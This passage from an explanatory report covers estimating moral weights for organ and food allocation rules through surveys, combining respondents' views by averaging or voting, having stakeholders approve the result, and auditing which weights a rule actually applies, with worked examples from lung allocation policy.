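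People who are undecided but have to answer may fall back on a shortcut. Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five attributes. When undecided, the simulated people chose at random, followed their most important attribute, or picked the patient most like themselves. The weights fitted to their answers were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Following the most important attribute inflated its weight by 13 percentage points on average. The resulting rules lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the value at stake in typical cases, but 17 to 39% in the worst cases.

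Letting the simulated people report indecision made the weights much more accurate. In one setting, the total error after 100 questions was 0.014, out of a maximum of 2. It was 0.16 with forced answers, even when people resolved their indecision exactly as the standard model assumes, and 0.34 when the computer threw away undecided answers. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent hardly helped, so a single "I can't decide" button is probably enough for estimating weights.

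These simulated people always used the button as intended, but real people may press it to save effort. A few questions in which one patient is obviously the better choice would help identify respondents who do this.

### Cut-offs and other rules in people's reasoning

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 American adults talked through three choices between kidney patients. Half used cut-offs or otherwise reinterpreted the numbers they were given. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Four counted waiting time only when it was between five and ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis. Two thought a patient's children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. In hard cases, eight participants decided by a single attribute,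 and four gave each patient points.

Four participants also changed their minds during the interview. A different participant, who chose a patient with a dependent over someone who would gain ten more years, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si went back through the transcripts and found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20. The interviewers had deliberately picked hard pairs, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

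The interviews are more useful for identifying which rules to test for than for estimating how common they are, because twenty people is a small sample and people don't always know how they decide. Many participants also said that weighting the attributes and adding them up best described what they did, although they could give only relative weights, not exact ones.

A composite score can handle some of these rules. A cut-off is just a rating scale with a step in it, like the lung score's points for patients under 18. Counting children only when the patient is young requires an extra attribute, such as "young patient with dependents". Ignoring small differences is harder. One participant dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and decided on life years instead. Suppose someone puts waiting time first but ignores differences of two years or less:

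| Patient | Years waited | Life years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 12 |

This person prefers B to A and C to B because the waits in each pair are close, so the person decides by life years. But A has waited four years longer than C, so the person also prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, so any score will contradict at least one of them.

### What a smooth weight gets wrong

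An analyst who doesn't look for cut-offs can easily miss one. Grace, an invented respondent, thinks that having dependents is worth six extra years of life gained, whether the patient has one dependent or three, but the analyst assumes that every dependent adds the same amount. If the patients in the survey have zero to three dependents and would gain 0 to 25 years, with all values equally likely, the weight that correctly predicts the highest number of her answers is two years per dependent.

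| First patient | Second patient | Grace's totals | Fitted totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, gains 10 years | No dependents, gains 14 years | 16 to 14 | 12 to 14 |
| 1 dependent, gains 12 years | 3 dependents, gains 10 years | 18 to 16 | 14 to 16 |

The fitted model gives too little weight to the first dependent and too much to the others, so it picks the wrong patient in both pairs. Yet it matches Grace's choice on about 94% of randomly chosen pairs, because the difference in life years is usually large enough to outweigh the error.

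A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that the model has the right form. A better test is to estimate a separate coefficient for each number of dependents, as the Australian intensive care survey did for ages. Designers can also add pairs close to a suspected cut-off. If people give up several life years for a first dependent and none for a second, a smooth weight is wrong.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models designed to detect such rules automatically. Each of these models first learns how a person converts each attribute into points. The conversion can include steps and can depend on another attribute. The model then adds up each patient's points and compares the two totals as a logit model does. The researchers tested them on participants from the two studies of repeated questions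 and on five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews. The table shows the share of held-out answers that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was four points better than the logistic model for simulated people, whose cut-offs the researchers had built in. For real people it was at most one point better, which is small compared with the variation between participants. The two-stage model's main advantage is showing how someone may be deciding. For one participant, the step from no dependents to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and life years mattered only when the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model predicted 78% of that person's held-out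 answers, compared with 76% for the logistic model and 70% for the tree.

These results are also good evidence for weighted sums. They predicted about nine in ten answers without any cut-offs, though the heart transplant study's weights predicted only 76% of answers to new questions. Most of the pairs were random, and many would have been easy. A weighted sum is a reasonable default for typical patients, but designers should still test the cases where a cut-off would change the result.

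### Priorities that no single comparison can show

Some moral views are about the whole pattern of decisions. A person may want each region to get a fair share of organs, no group to fall too far behind, or two patients who differ only in race to get the same treatment. Flanigan and Si call these priorities inseparable, because the right choice in one case depends on what happens in others.

Suppose two kidneys arrive, and each could go to a patient in the north or one in the south. A respondent whose family lives in the north puts a weight of 0.9 on each region getting one kidney and 0.1 on the share going north. The survey asks about each kidney separately. The fair choice for one kidney depends on where the other goes, which the respondent doesn't know, so the respondent chooses north both times because of the slight preference for it. The rule fitted to these answers sends both kidneys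 north. By the respondent's own weights, that result scores 0.1, while one kidney per region would score 0.95.

Asking more questions wouldn't help, because Flanigan and Si proved that when the reasons on each side balance exactly like this, the answers differ from those of a person who doesn't care about fairness only in how noisy they are. A less balanced priority does affect the answers, but the effect can be misleading. If the respondent cared only about shares and wanted 55% of kidneys to go north, leaving the north with nothing would be slightly worse than leaving the south with nothing. Each answer would then lean north, and the fitted rule would again send every kidney there.

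The proof assumes that respondents treat every possible pattern of other decisions alike. But real people may have the current system in mind. Someone who knows that rural patients get fewer transplants might choose the rural patient each time. The analyst would probably read these choices as support for a permanent rural bonus, which would stay in the rule after the gap had closed.

Questions about overall results avoid this problem, since people can say directly what share of transplants each group should get. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. They have not yet tested this with real respondents, and turning a phrase like "a fair share" into a formula would take care.

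### How wide the error bars should be

The repeated sessions roughly show how much one person's weights change from day to day. If attribute differences are equally likely in every direction, the share of pairs on which two weighted sums disagree equals the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two sessions with the same person disagreed on 17% of pairs, which corresponds to an angle of 31 degrees between the sessions, or about 22 degrees between each session and the person's average.

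If the person weights five attributes equally, an angle of that size typically moves each 20% weight by about eight percentage points. The 95% range for a weight from a single session then runs from about 4% to 36%. The same calculation for the fixed rules gives five points, so part of the uncertainty comes from having only 60 answers. Because the squares of independent errors add, instability alone accounts for about six points. Ten sessions would reduce the total error to about two and a half points.

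Instability matters much less for the average of a large group. If people's day-to-day changes are independent, averaging over 100 people reduces the eight points to less than one, and the usual margin of error already includes this. It doesn't include a shift that affects everyone at once, such as the reaction to a news story about a transplant. Designers can check for such a shift by surveying a new sample a few months later.

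Average weights from a small committee are less precise. If 12 members each answer 60 questions once, the 95% margin of error on an average weight of 20% is about five percentage points, even if the weights are meant to represent only those members. An auditor who later compares the committee's weights with the rule's should allow for at least that much error before calling a difference a mismatch.

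## Combining people's answers and asking them to approve the rule

An allocation rule uses one set of weights, but a survey can produce hundreds of sets. Designers have to decide how to combine them, and different methods can put different patients first. They also need to show people the result, because nobody has agreed to it yet.

### Four ways to combine answers

The simplest method is to fit weights to each person's answers and then average the weights. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used it in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* to combine the views of 1.3 million people who had compared possible accidents involving a self-driving car.

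Most conjoint surveys pool the data, fitting one model to everybody's answers without estimating each person's weights. This works even if each person answers only a few questions, but people who answer more questions count for more. Designers can also average within each group and then count every group equally, as the transplant network did in its lung exercise.

In "virtual democracy", a computer keeps a separate model of each person's preferences instead of combining them into one set of weights. Whenever an organ becomes available, every model ranks the patients, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

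Suppose Elena and Raj are waiting for the same organ and a rule counts only urgency and survival. Elena's ratings are 0.8 for urgency and 0.4 for survival, and Raj's are 0.4 and 0.8.

| Group | Weight on urgency | Weight on survival | Elena's lead in points | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40% | 60% | −8 | Raj |
| Clinicians | 45% | 55% | −4 | Raj |
| Public | 80% | 20% | +24 | Elena |
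| Average of the groups | 55% | 45% | +4 | |

Averaging puts Elena first by four points, but Raj wins the vote by two groups to one. The average counts the size of each lead, so the public's 24-point lead for Elena outweighs the two small leads for Raj. This doesn't mean that the public feels more strongly than the other groups, since every group's weights add up to 100%.

The result also depends on giving the groups equal weight. If 70% of the respondents were clinicians, 20% patients and 10% members of the public, an average over individuals would put urgency at 47.5%, and Raj would win by two points.

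### Voting with predicted preferences

A fitted model sometimes gets a person's preferences wrong. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, looked for voting rules that are robust to such errors. They recommend the Borda count, in which each person's last choice gets no points, the second to last gets one, and so on. They proved that with many voters, prediction errors are very unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose Borda scores are far apart.

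Rules that always follow a consistent majority don't have this protection. Suppose 55% of people rank Raj just ahead of Elena, while 45% rank Elena first and Raj last. A model can easily swap two neighbors in a ranking, but is unlikely to move Raj from the bottom to the top. If the models swap the two for a fifth of Raj's supporters and for none of Elena's, his predicted support falls from 55% to 44%.

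A different weakness of the Borda count is that the result can depend on who else is waiting. Suppose two more patients join Elena and Raj, one rated 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for survival, the other 0.65 and 0.3. Both rate below Elena on urgency and survival, but the public's weights put them ahead of Raj. Patients and clinicians each give Raj three points and Elena two, while the public gives Elena three and Raj none. Elena now wins by seven points to six, although nothing about her or Raj has changed. A hospital would struggle to explain this result to Raj. A composite score avoids the problem.

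Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once the individual models have been merged into a single summary model, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under most common voting rules, so they didn't have to choose between those rules. The summary model treats society as one person whose answers vary at random, so it no longer contains the opposing groups that lead voting rules to produce different winners. Kahng and colleagues warn that merging the models may lose a lot of accuracy. A self-driving car has no time to run a million models, but speed matters much less for an organ offer. For medicine, the main advantage of a single set of weights is that anyone can read them and check a patient's score by hand.

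### When a pooled model contradicts everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the standard way of fitting one weighted sum to everybody's comparisons can violate two basic conditions, even if every person provides a complete ranking. The first is that if everyone ranks patient A above patient B, the rule should too. The second is that if some weighted sum agrees with the majority on every pair of patients, the rule should rank patients as that sum does.

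The proof uses six options, but a smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of people put 80% of the weight on urgency and 20% on survival, while the other 40% do the reverse. Everyone answers three questions according to their own weights.

| First patient's lead on urgency | First patient's lead on survival | Share choosing the first patient |
|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | −0.3 | 60% |
| +0.3 | −0.7 | 60% |
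| 0 | +0.02 | 100% |

In a logit model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. The split is the same in both pairs, even though the first patient has a smaller advantage in urgency and a larger disadvantage in survival in the second pair. A weighted sum can match both splits only if poor survival counts in a patient's favor. Fitted to those two pairs, the model gives urgency a weight of 0.41 and survival a weight of −0.41.

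Adding the third pair changes the weights only to 0.51 and −0.26, because the patients differ so little, by about 37 days of expected survival on the lung score's scale. The fitted rule ranks the patient with 37 fewer days first, although every respondent preferred the other patient. It also breaks the majority condition, because the larger group's own weights agree with the majority on all three pairs.

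Averaging the individual weights avoids the first problem. Here it gives urgency 56% of the weight and survival 44%. If every person's weights put the same patient ahead, the average weights always do too. The result can still go against the majority, as it did with Elena and Raj. Designers who pool answers should check for weights with the wrong sign and for unanimous choices that the rule reverses. Banning negative weights would not fully fix this example, because the best remaining weight on survival is zero, which leaves the two patients in the third pair tied.

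Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. It fills the list from the top, each time choosing the patient who beats the most others by majority vote. It considers only patients whom a weighted sum could put in that place without reversing a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical, so the proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real surveys. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than standard fitting on both simulated and real preferences.

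### The majority objection

Averaging can also give a minority too little influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) modeled a population of two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same weights. They found that when the groups disagree, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population. Under their formula, a 30% minority that cares about entirely different attributes from the majority wins about 26% of these cases. It wins only about 12.5% if the groups' views are nearly opposite, with an angle of 150 degrees between their weights.

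In medical allocation, the shortfall will usually be closer to the milder case, because most people agree that urgency and survival should raise a patient's priority. If two groups agree on whether each attribute should raise or lower priority, the angle between their weight vectors can't exceed 90 degrees.

The objection is stronger if people exaggerate. Suppose a 70% majority wants urgency to have 60% of the weight and a 30% minority wants 20%. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 48%. If the minority claims to want 0%, the majority can claim to want 86%, which brings the average to 60%. Feffer and colleagues proved that in their model, the majority wins every disputed case whenever this kind of exaggeration settles into a stable outcome.

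In *WeBuildAI*, a study of food donation, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) doubt that people could benefit from exaggerating their answers, because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions and it is hard to know which answers would help. This argument is less convincing for organ allocation, because past donors can easily see that asking for more points for their group would help it.

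Several other methods protect minorities or reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but each has a drawback. Taking the median of each weight discourages exaggeration, but with two groups like these the median is always the majority's weight. Picking one person at random and using their weights gives a minority its proportional share on average, and nobody gains by lying. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead has a model of each person vote on each case, with rules meant to give groups a fair share of influence over many decisions. According to the paper, the self-driving car survey had only 13 comparisons per respondent, too few for accurate individual models. Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion between the groups, because a better formula can't by itself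 reconcile conflicting values.

### Random weights in a kidney exchange

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) tried a method close to picking a person at random. The paper used the 289 participants' answers from the earlier kidney exchange study to estimate the distribution of weights on age, drinking and health across people. Each time a new patient and donor joined a simulated exchange, the algorithm drew a new set of weights from this distribution and used it to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. As before, the exchange first maximized the number of transplants.

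Freedman compared the algorithms by how each recipient's patient type ranked under the randomly drawn weights, from 1 for the most preferred type to 8 for the least.

| Algorithm | Median of the average ranks |
|---|---|
| Randomly drawn weights | 3.24 |
| One fixed set of scores | 3.66 |
| All patients equal | 4.06 |

All three matched about 62% of patients. The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because Freedman judged the results by the same random weights the new algorithm used to choose recipients. The change in who got kidneys is more informative. With fixed scores, the exchange almost always matched the most popular type of patient, while random weights gave the less popular types a better chance.

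The drawback is that two patients with identical traits can get different priority because of a random draw. This is easier to defend when breaking ties, where the alternative is often an arbitrary choice, than when deciding who most needs a lung.

### What people chose when they saw their own models

Before people can endorse weights combined by any of these methods, they need to see how the rule ranks sample patients and what effects it would have, and have a chance to amend it. Lee and colleagues carried out much of this process over a year with the staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organizations of 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food to organizations such as shelters and food pantries.

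Participants chose between pairs of organizations that might receive a donation, and a computer fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. They then wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to factors such as travel time and poverty. Thirteen people answered another 50 to 100 questions so that the researchers could update the models fitted to their answers. Finally, each participant saw the fitted model and their own scoring rule as graphs labeled only X and Y, and went through the cases in which the two differed from each other or from the participant's choices.

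Of the 15 people who compared the two, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written. For the 14 people with accuracy figures, the fitted models predicted 83% of new answers on average and the written rules 78%. Many people had updated their fitted model last, so more people may have chosen it partly because it reflected their latest thinking.

The reasons people gave are more useful than the totals. Four of the five people who preferred their own rule said it was better at weighing what mattered and ignoring what didn't. Some fitted models, for example, kept adding points for larger organizations. The fifth person preferred his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that predicted 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices. If he was right about his own views, the fitted model had accurately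 learned choices he didn't endorse.

The method also influenced what people asked for. One staff member's written rule emphasized poverty and income, but her answers to the paired questions emphasized travel time. After comparing the two, she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A designer who used only one method would have missed this conflict.

### From individual models to an approved rule

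The participants also discussed how much each group's models should count, and on average gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the total vote. Nearly all participants wanted the staff to have the largest share because the staff knew the whole operation. But how much each group should count is a moral judgment, and reviewers should have to approve it along with the weights.

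The algorithm combined 23 individual models using a Borda count. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, it spread the food more evenly than the staff had, sent more of it to poorer areas, and shortened the median journey from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The nonprofit had not yet started using the algorithm when *WeBuildAI* came out.

For a medical rule, reviewers should see projections like these for each group of patients before they decide. Flanigan and Si point out that some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions, so sample cases alone aren't enough. The sample cases should include close calls, such as the one between Elena and Raj, and pairs on which the groups disagree. Reviewers then need to be able to accept the rule, ask for specific changes or reject it. If they ask for changes, the designers should rerun the projections and show reviewers the new results.

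People may also approve whatever the designers put in front of them. To test for this, the designers could show a random half of the reviewers a rule that puts 45% of the weight on urgency and show the other half a rule that puts 60% on it. If both halves approve, their approval supports a range of weights but is poor evidence for any particular weight within it.

### What the approval should leave on record

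A range is usually a more honest record than a single number, but it can leave some cases undecided. If reviewers accept any weight on urgency from 45% to 60%, the order of Elena and Raj remains open, because it changes at 50%. Separate ranges for each attribute can also allow combinations that nobody approved. Someone might accept 60% for urgency, 30% for survival and 10% for distance, but reject 45%, 45% and 10%. The designers should therefore record complete sets of weights, along with:

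- The rating scales, sample cases and projections that reviewers saw, and the date and version of the rule.
- The method of combining answers, and each group's share of the influence.
- The sets of weights that reviewers accepted and rejected, with the numbers on each side.
- Any vetoes, and any limits on how far one attribute can outweigh another.
- Dissenting views, the reasons for them, and any changes the designers made in response.

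Objections can be informative even when nearly everyone approves of the rule, and a record of approval alone would leave them out. One volunteer at 412 Food Rescue called the combined algorithm fair, but trusted the organization less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access. She also couldn't tell whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

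People may also find mistakes in the record after the approval. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) found that documentation of public participation in AI projects is uneven, and it proposes a public database in which communities can attach corrections and disputes to each entry. Each entry would also have a grade for the evidence behind it, so that readers could tell a well-documented approval from an organization's unsupported claim to have consulted people.

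## Recovering the weights a rule actually applies

After reviewers approve a set of weights, an auditor still has to find out which weights the rule applies to patients. Reading the policy may not be enough, because a tiered rule has no written weights, a learned rule may spread them over thousands of parameters, and a programmer may have coded the policy wrongly. The auditor can instead infer the weights from what the rule does, using a method that depends on what access they have.

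| What the auditor has | What to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Past rankings | Fit a rank-ordered logit model | Attributes tend to move together in real patients |
| A working copy of the rule | Submit invented patients with random attributes | Some invented patients are unlike any real one |
| Records of who got treatment | Use inverse optimization | Many sets of weights can explain the same decisions |

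### Fitting a score to past rankings

A ranking contains a series of choices. If a rule lists patients A, B and C in that order, it has in effect chosen A from all three and then B from the remaining two. The rank-ordered logit model treats each step like a choice in a conjoint survey, so the probability of the whole list is

P(A, B, C) = e^V_A / (e^V_A + e^V_B + e^V_C) × e^V_B / (e^V_B + e^V_C)

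where V is a patient's weighted sum. If the three sums are 1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of this order is 51% × 62%, or about 32%. As with survey answers, a computer searches for the coefficients that make the actual lists most probable.

An algorithm with fixed rules always produces the same list from the same inputs, so the randomness in the model represents whatever the weighted sum doesn't capture, such as a hard boundary or a missing attribute. If some weighted sum reproduced every list exactly, the search for the best-fitting coefficients would never end, because larger coefficients would always fit slightly better. The auditor could then solve for the weights directly, without the model.

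### The old American lung policy

The 81% figure for proximity under the old American lung policy came from an analysis of this kind. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) used 6,466 match runs from 2018, the ranked lists of candidates that the matching system produced for 5,913 adult donors. The lists averaged 402 candidates, for a total of 2.6 million ranked places, and many candidates appeared on several lists.

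The model had four attributes. The first was medical priority, measured by the lung allocation score then in use, which ran from 0 to 100. The other three were distance from the donor, whether the blood type was identical to the donor's or only compatible, and whether the candidate was under 12.

| Attribute | Effect on the fitted score | Range in the data | Largest difference | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
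| Proximity | −0.007 per nautical mile | 0 to 4,415 miles | 30.9 | 81% |
| Medical priority | +0.040 per point | 0 to 96 points | 3.8 | 10% |
| Identical blood type | +2.016 | No or yes | 2.0 | 5% |
| Under 12 | −1.601 | No or yes | 1.6 | 4% |

Children lost points because the policy offered adult lungs to older candidates first. A separate model of 534 lists for donors under 18 gave almost the same coefficients for distance and medical priority, but children gained points in that model.

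The coefficients also show how much of one factor equals a given amount of another. Twenty-five points of medical priority add 25 × 0.040 = 1 to the fitted score, as much as being 1/0.007 = 143 miles closer. An identical blood type adds as much as being 288 miles closer. These figures are approximate because Stewart and colleagues calculated them from rounded coefficients. A distance coefficient that rounds to 0.007 could be anything from 0.0065 to 0.0075, so 25 points could be equivalent to between about 130 and 155 miles.

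To check the fit, the researchers used the score to re-rank the candidates on 2,359 of the lists. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.80, so the score and the policy agreed on about 90% of pairs. On the worst list it was 0.27. One list with 873 candidates had the median tau of 0.81, which still implies more than 36,000 reversed pairs.

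A model may also fit well on average over the whole list but poorly at the top, where the offers go. It learns from the order of the 300th and 301st candidates as well as the order of the first two. An auditor who mainly cares about who gets the organ could refit the model to the first ten or twenty places and see whether the coefficients change.

### Why importance depends on the range

Proximity's 81% share depends on including candidates 4,415 miles away, who are rarely serious contenders for a lung. With the coefficients held fixed, a shorter range of distances gives very different shares:

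| Distances included | Proximity | Medical priority | Blood type | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,415 miles | 81% | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Up to 1,000 miles | 48% | 27% | 14% | 11% |
| Up to 500 miles | 32% | 35% | 18% | 15% |

The rows for 1,000 and 500 miles are calculated from the study's distance coefficient, not reported in the study. Multiplying the coefficient by these shorter ranges gives 7.0 and 3.5 instead of 30.9, and the shares are recalculated from those values.

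With a 500-mile range, medical priority becomes the most important attribute, although no patient's position has changed and 25 points are still worth 143 miles. An auditor should report each share with its range, and choose a range that covers the patients who realistically compete for the same organ. Exchange rates are safer to compare between studies because they don't depend on the range, as long as the rating scales are straight lines. The transplant professionals shocked by the 81% might have been less shocked by 32%, but they would still have had good reason to object to the policy's hard boundaries, which neither percentage reflects.

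### Boundaries that a linear fit blurs

The old policy sorted candidates into zones, with boundaries at 250, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,500 miles. Distance had no effect within a zone but overrode medical priority between zones, so the trade-off of 25 points for 143 miles didn't apply to any actual pair of candidates.

Stewart and colleagues describe their distance coefficient as a blend of these two extremes. They chose a straight line to show what a continuous version of the policy might look like. That was reasonable for designing a new score, but an audit using the same line would misdescribe the old rule. In their example, the old rule ranked a candidate 200 miles away with a medical priority of 50 ahead of one 251 miles away with a priority of 90. The fitted score puts the second candidate ahead, 2.9 to 1.6.

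The error can be large even over short distances. With the coefficient held fixed, proximity accounts for 19% of the weight among candidates within 250 miles, although the policy gave it no weight at those distances.

To look for boundaries, an auditor can replace the single distance coefficient with a separate one for each band of, say, 50 miles. If the rule uses zones, the coefficients will be similar within a zone and jump at its edge. The auditor can also count exceptions to an apparent priority. If adults in the inner zone came ahead of adults in the next zone in every one of 10,000 pairs, the rule almost certainly gives the inner zone strict priority. The auditor should report this in words, because no finite weight describes it.

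Strict priority between groups of patients can also disappear from a linear fit. For lungs from donors under 18, the policy put children under 12 ahead of adolescents within 1,000 miles. Yet the two groups had almost the same coefficients in the model, 1.946 and 1.928, a difference equivalent to less than three miles. This may be partly because young children didn't have a lung allocation score, so the model had no common measure of medical priority for the two groups.

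### Traits that move together

Patients' attributes are often correlated, which makes it hard to tell which ones a rule uses. Suppose a rule gives one point for each year of waiting and nothing for age, but patients over 60 have waited five years on average and younger patients three. An auditor whose data lack waiting time will estimate that being over 60 adds about two points. Older patients do tend to rank higher under this rule, but only because they have waited longer. The apparent bonus for age would disappear if the hospital cleared the backlog of older patients.

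Leaving a characteristic out of the model can also hide discrimination. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) note that if an analyst leaves out race, a racially biased policy may appear to favor a level of income that is correlated with race. They advise including the characteristics that people think should count as well as any that might reveal bias.

If the model includes every attribute, the data may not show which of two correlated attributes is responsible for the rule's decisions. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two attributes makes the margins of error on their coefficients about 2.3 times as wide as with no correlation. A rank-ordered logit has a similar problem. Quadrupling the number of records only halves the margins of error.

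### Sending invented patients through the rule

An auditor with a working copy of the rule can remove these correlations by testing it on invented patients. A computer chooses each attribute independently at random, the rule ranks the patients in pairs or longer lists, and the auditor analyzes the rankings as in a conjoint survey. Dickerson and colleagues' test of language models on 28 pairs of kidney patients was a small version of this, but with fixed profiles.

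Fatigue limits how many pairs a survey respondent can compare, but an auditor can submit thousands to an algorithm and test combinations of attributes that a human survey would have to omit. If the rule reports scores as well as rankings, the auditor can trace an attribute's rating scale directly by changing that attribute in small steps while holding the others constant.

An auditor who sees only how a rule orders patients can find its exchange rate between medical priority and distance by changing one patient's distance until the order flips. Suppose Paul has a medical priority of 50 and is 200 miles from the donor. Irene has a higher priority and the same blood type. The auditor increases Irene's distance from the donor until Paul ranks first. The table compares the old zone policy with the weighted sum fitted to it.

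| Irene's medical priority | Weighted sum puts Paul first beyond | Zone policy puts Paul first beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 257 miles | 250 miles |
| 70 | 314 miles | 250 miles |
| 90 | 429 miles | 250 miles |

Under the weighted sum, every ten extra points of priority let Irene be 57 miles farther away before the order flips. Under the zone policy, the order flips at the same distance however ill she is, and that distance is the zone boundary. If the flip lies between 200 and 500 miles, the auditor can find it to within a mile in nine questions by halving the interval each time.

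The auditor must also choose which inputs to vary. In the current lung score, changing a patient's predicted survival shows how many points each predicted day is worth. Changing the patient's age and letting the software recalculate the prediction shows how much age counts indirectly. Both tests are useful because age can affect the score through the prediction even when the rule gives it no explicit points. The same approach works for a forbidden trait or a suspected proxy, such as needing help with washing and dressing.

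Randomly generated patient profiles can mislead an auditor who is testing a learned rule. They might include a six-year-old with a disease that only older adults get, and the model's score for that patient would mostly reflect how it happens to extrapolate. To avoid this, the auditor can start with real patients' records and change one attribute at a time within plausible limits. Hospitals may also be using a different version of the software from the copy the auditor received. The auditor can check for this by running a few hundred past cases through the copy and comparing the results with the original rankings.

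### When only the decisions are known

Sometimes the records show who got a treatment and who was available, but not the full ranking. Inverse optimization is designed for this kind of problem. Ordinary optimization starts with an objective and finds the best decision. Inverse optimization starts with the decisions and looks for an objective that would make them the best available, as Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, explain in their review of the field. For a composite score, the recovered weights must give each chosen patient at least as many points as everyone the rule passed over:

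w₁r₁(chosen) + … + wₙrₙ(chosen) ≥ w₁r₁(other) + … + wₙrₙ(other)

Suppose a rule counts only urgency and survival, and an auditor has three decisions, each between two patients.

| Chosen patient's lead on urgency | Chosen patient's lead on survival | Weight on urgency must be |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | −0.2 | At least 40% |
| −0.2 | +0.5 | At most 71% |
| +0.1 | −0.3 | At least 75% |

Any weight from 40 to 71% is consistent with the first two decisions. Each decision only sets a limit on the weights, so even a large set of records can leave a range of possible values, especially if most of the choices were easy. Chan and colleagues also warn of empty answers. For example, if every weight were zero, all patients would tie and every decision would be optimal. Requiring the weights to add up to 100% rules this out.

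Weights are harder to recover from a rule that plans ahead, such as one that tries to maximize rewards over a patient's whole time on the waiting list. An analyst could add a bonus when the patient reaches a certain stage of illness and subtract it when the patient leaves that stage, without changing which decisions are best. Infinitely many reward functions can therefore explain the same behavior.

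Many methods handle this by choosing the weights closest to a starting estimate. The result then depends partly on that estimate, so an auditor should also report the full range of weights that fit the decisions. If the published policy gives urgency 60%, the first two decisions fit it, but they would fit 45% equally well.

The third decision conflicts with the second, so no weight explains all three. The analyst can instead look for the weight that leaves the chosen patients the fewest points behind in total. That weight is 71%, which leaves the third chosen patient 1.4 points behind on a 100-point scale. The conflict could come from a missing attribute, a data error or a decision that ignored the rule. Chan and Lee (2017), in *Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization*, address a similar problem in radiation therapy for prostate cancer, where a doctor's treatment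 plan may not be the best one under any weights. They look for weights whose best plan is close to the doctor's and keeps its trade-offs.

Transplant records raise a further problem, because hospitals can turn down offers. If three hospitals refuse a lung and the fourth accepts it, the recipient was fourth on the list. An auditor who assumes the rule ranked that recipient first will estimate weights that partly reflect the hospitals' preferences. Auditors can avoid this by using records that list every offer in order.

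Clinicians' preferences can also change while the written policy stays the same. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) estimated which factors mattered in decisions to accept or reject donor livers at two-year intervals. A patient score was the main consideration when it was introduced, but became less important as clinicians grew reluctant to rely on one number. Pooling all the years would have produced an average that might not describe any single year.

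*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) presents another method for tracking such changes and applies it to liver transplant data. The method needs records of the situations clinicians faced and what they decided, but not the outcomes. The paper suggests using it to check whether a guideline worked. In its example, policymakers want clinicians to rely on two new factors, and the recovered weights show that only one gained importance.

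### Favoring a group or expecting it to benefit more

A rule may rank a group first because it gives more weight to that group's welfare, or because the group benefits more from treatment. The rankings can look the same either way. Suppose a rule treats a 30-year-old who would gain 12 years from a transplant as equal to a 60-year-old who would gain eight. It counts each year gained by the older patient as one and a half years gained by the younger one. But if most 30-year-olds would gain 20 years, they will usually come first, and an auditor who looked only at the rankings would wrongly conclude that the rule gives more weight to each year gained by a younger patient.

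Björkegren and colleagues developed a way to separate the two explanations and tested it on PROGRESA, a program that began giving cash to poor Mexican households in 1997. They assume that the program ranked households by

priority = w × (b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in child sickness + b₃ × change in missed school + a)

where w is the value placed on the household, the b's are the values placed on each outcome, and a is the value of giving the money whatever its effects.

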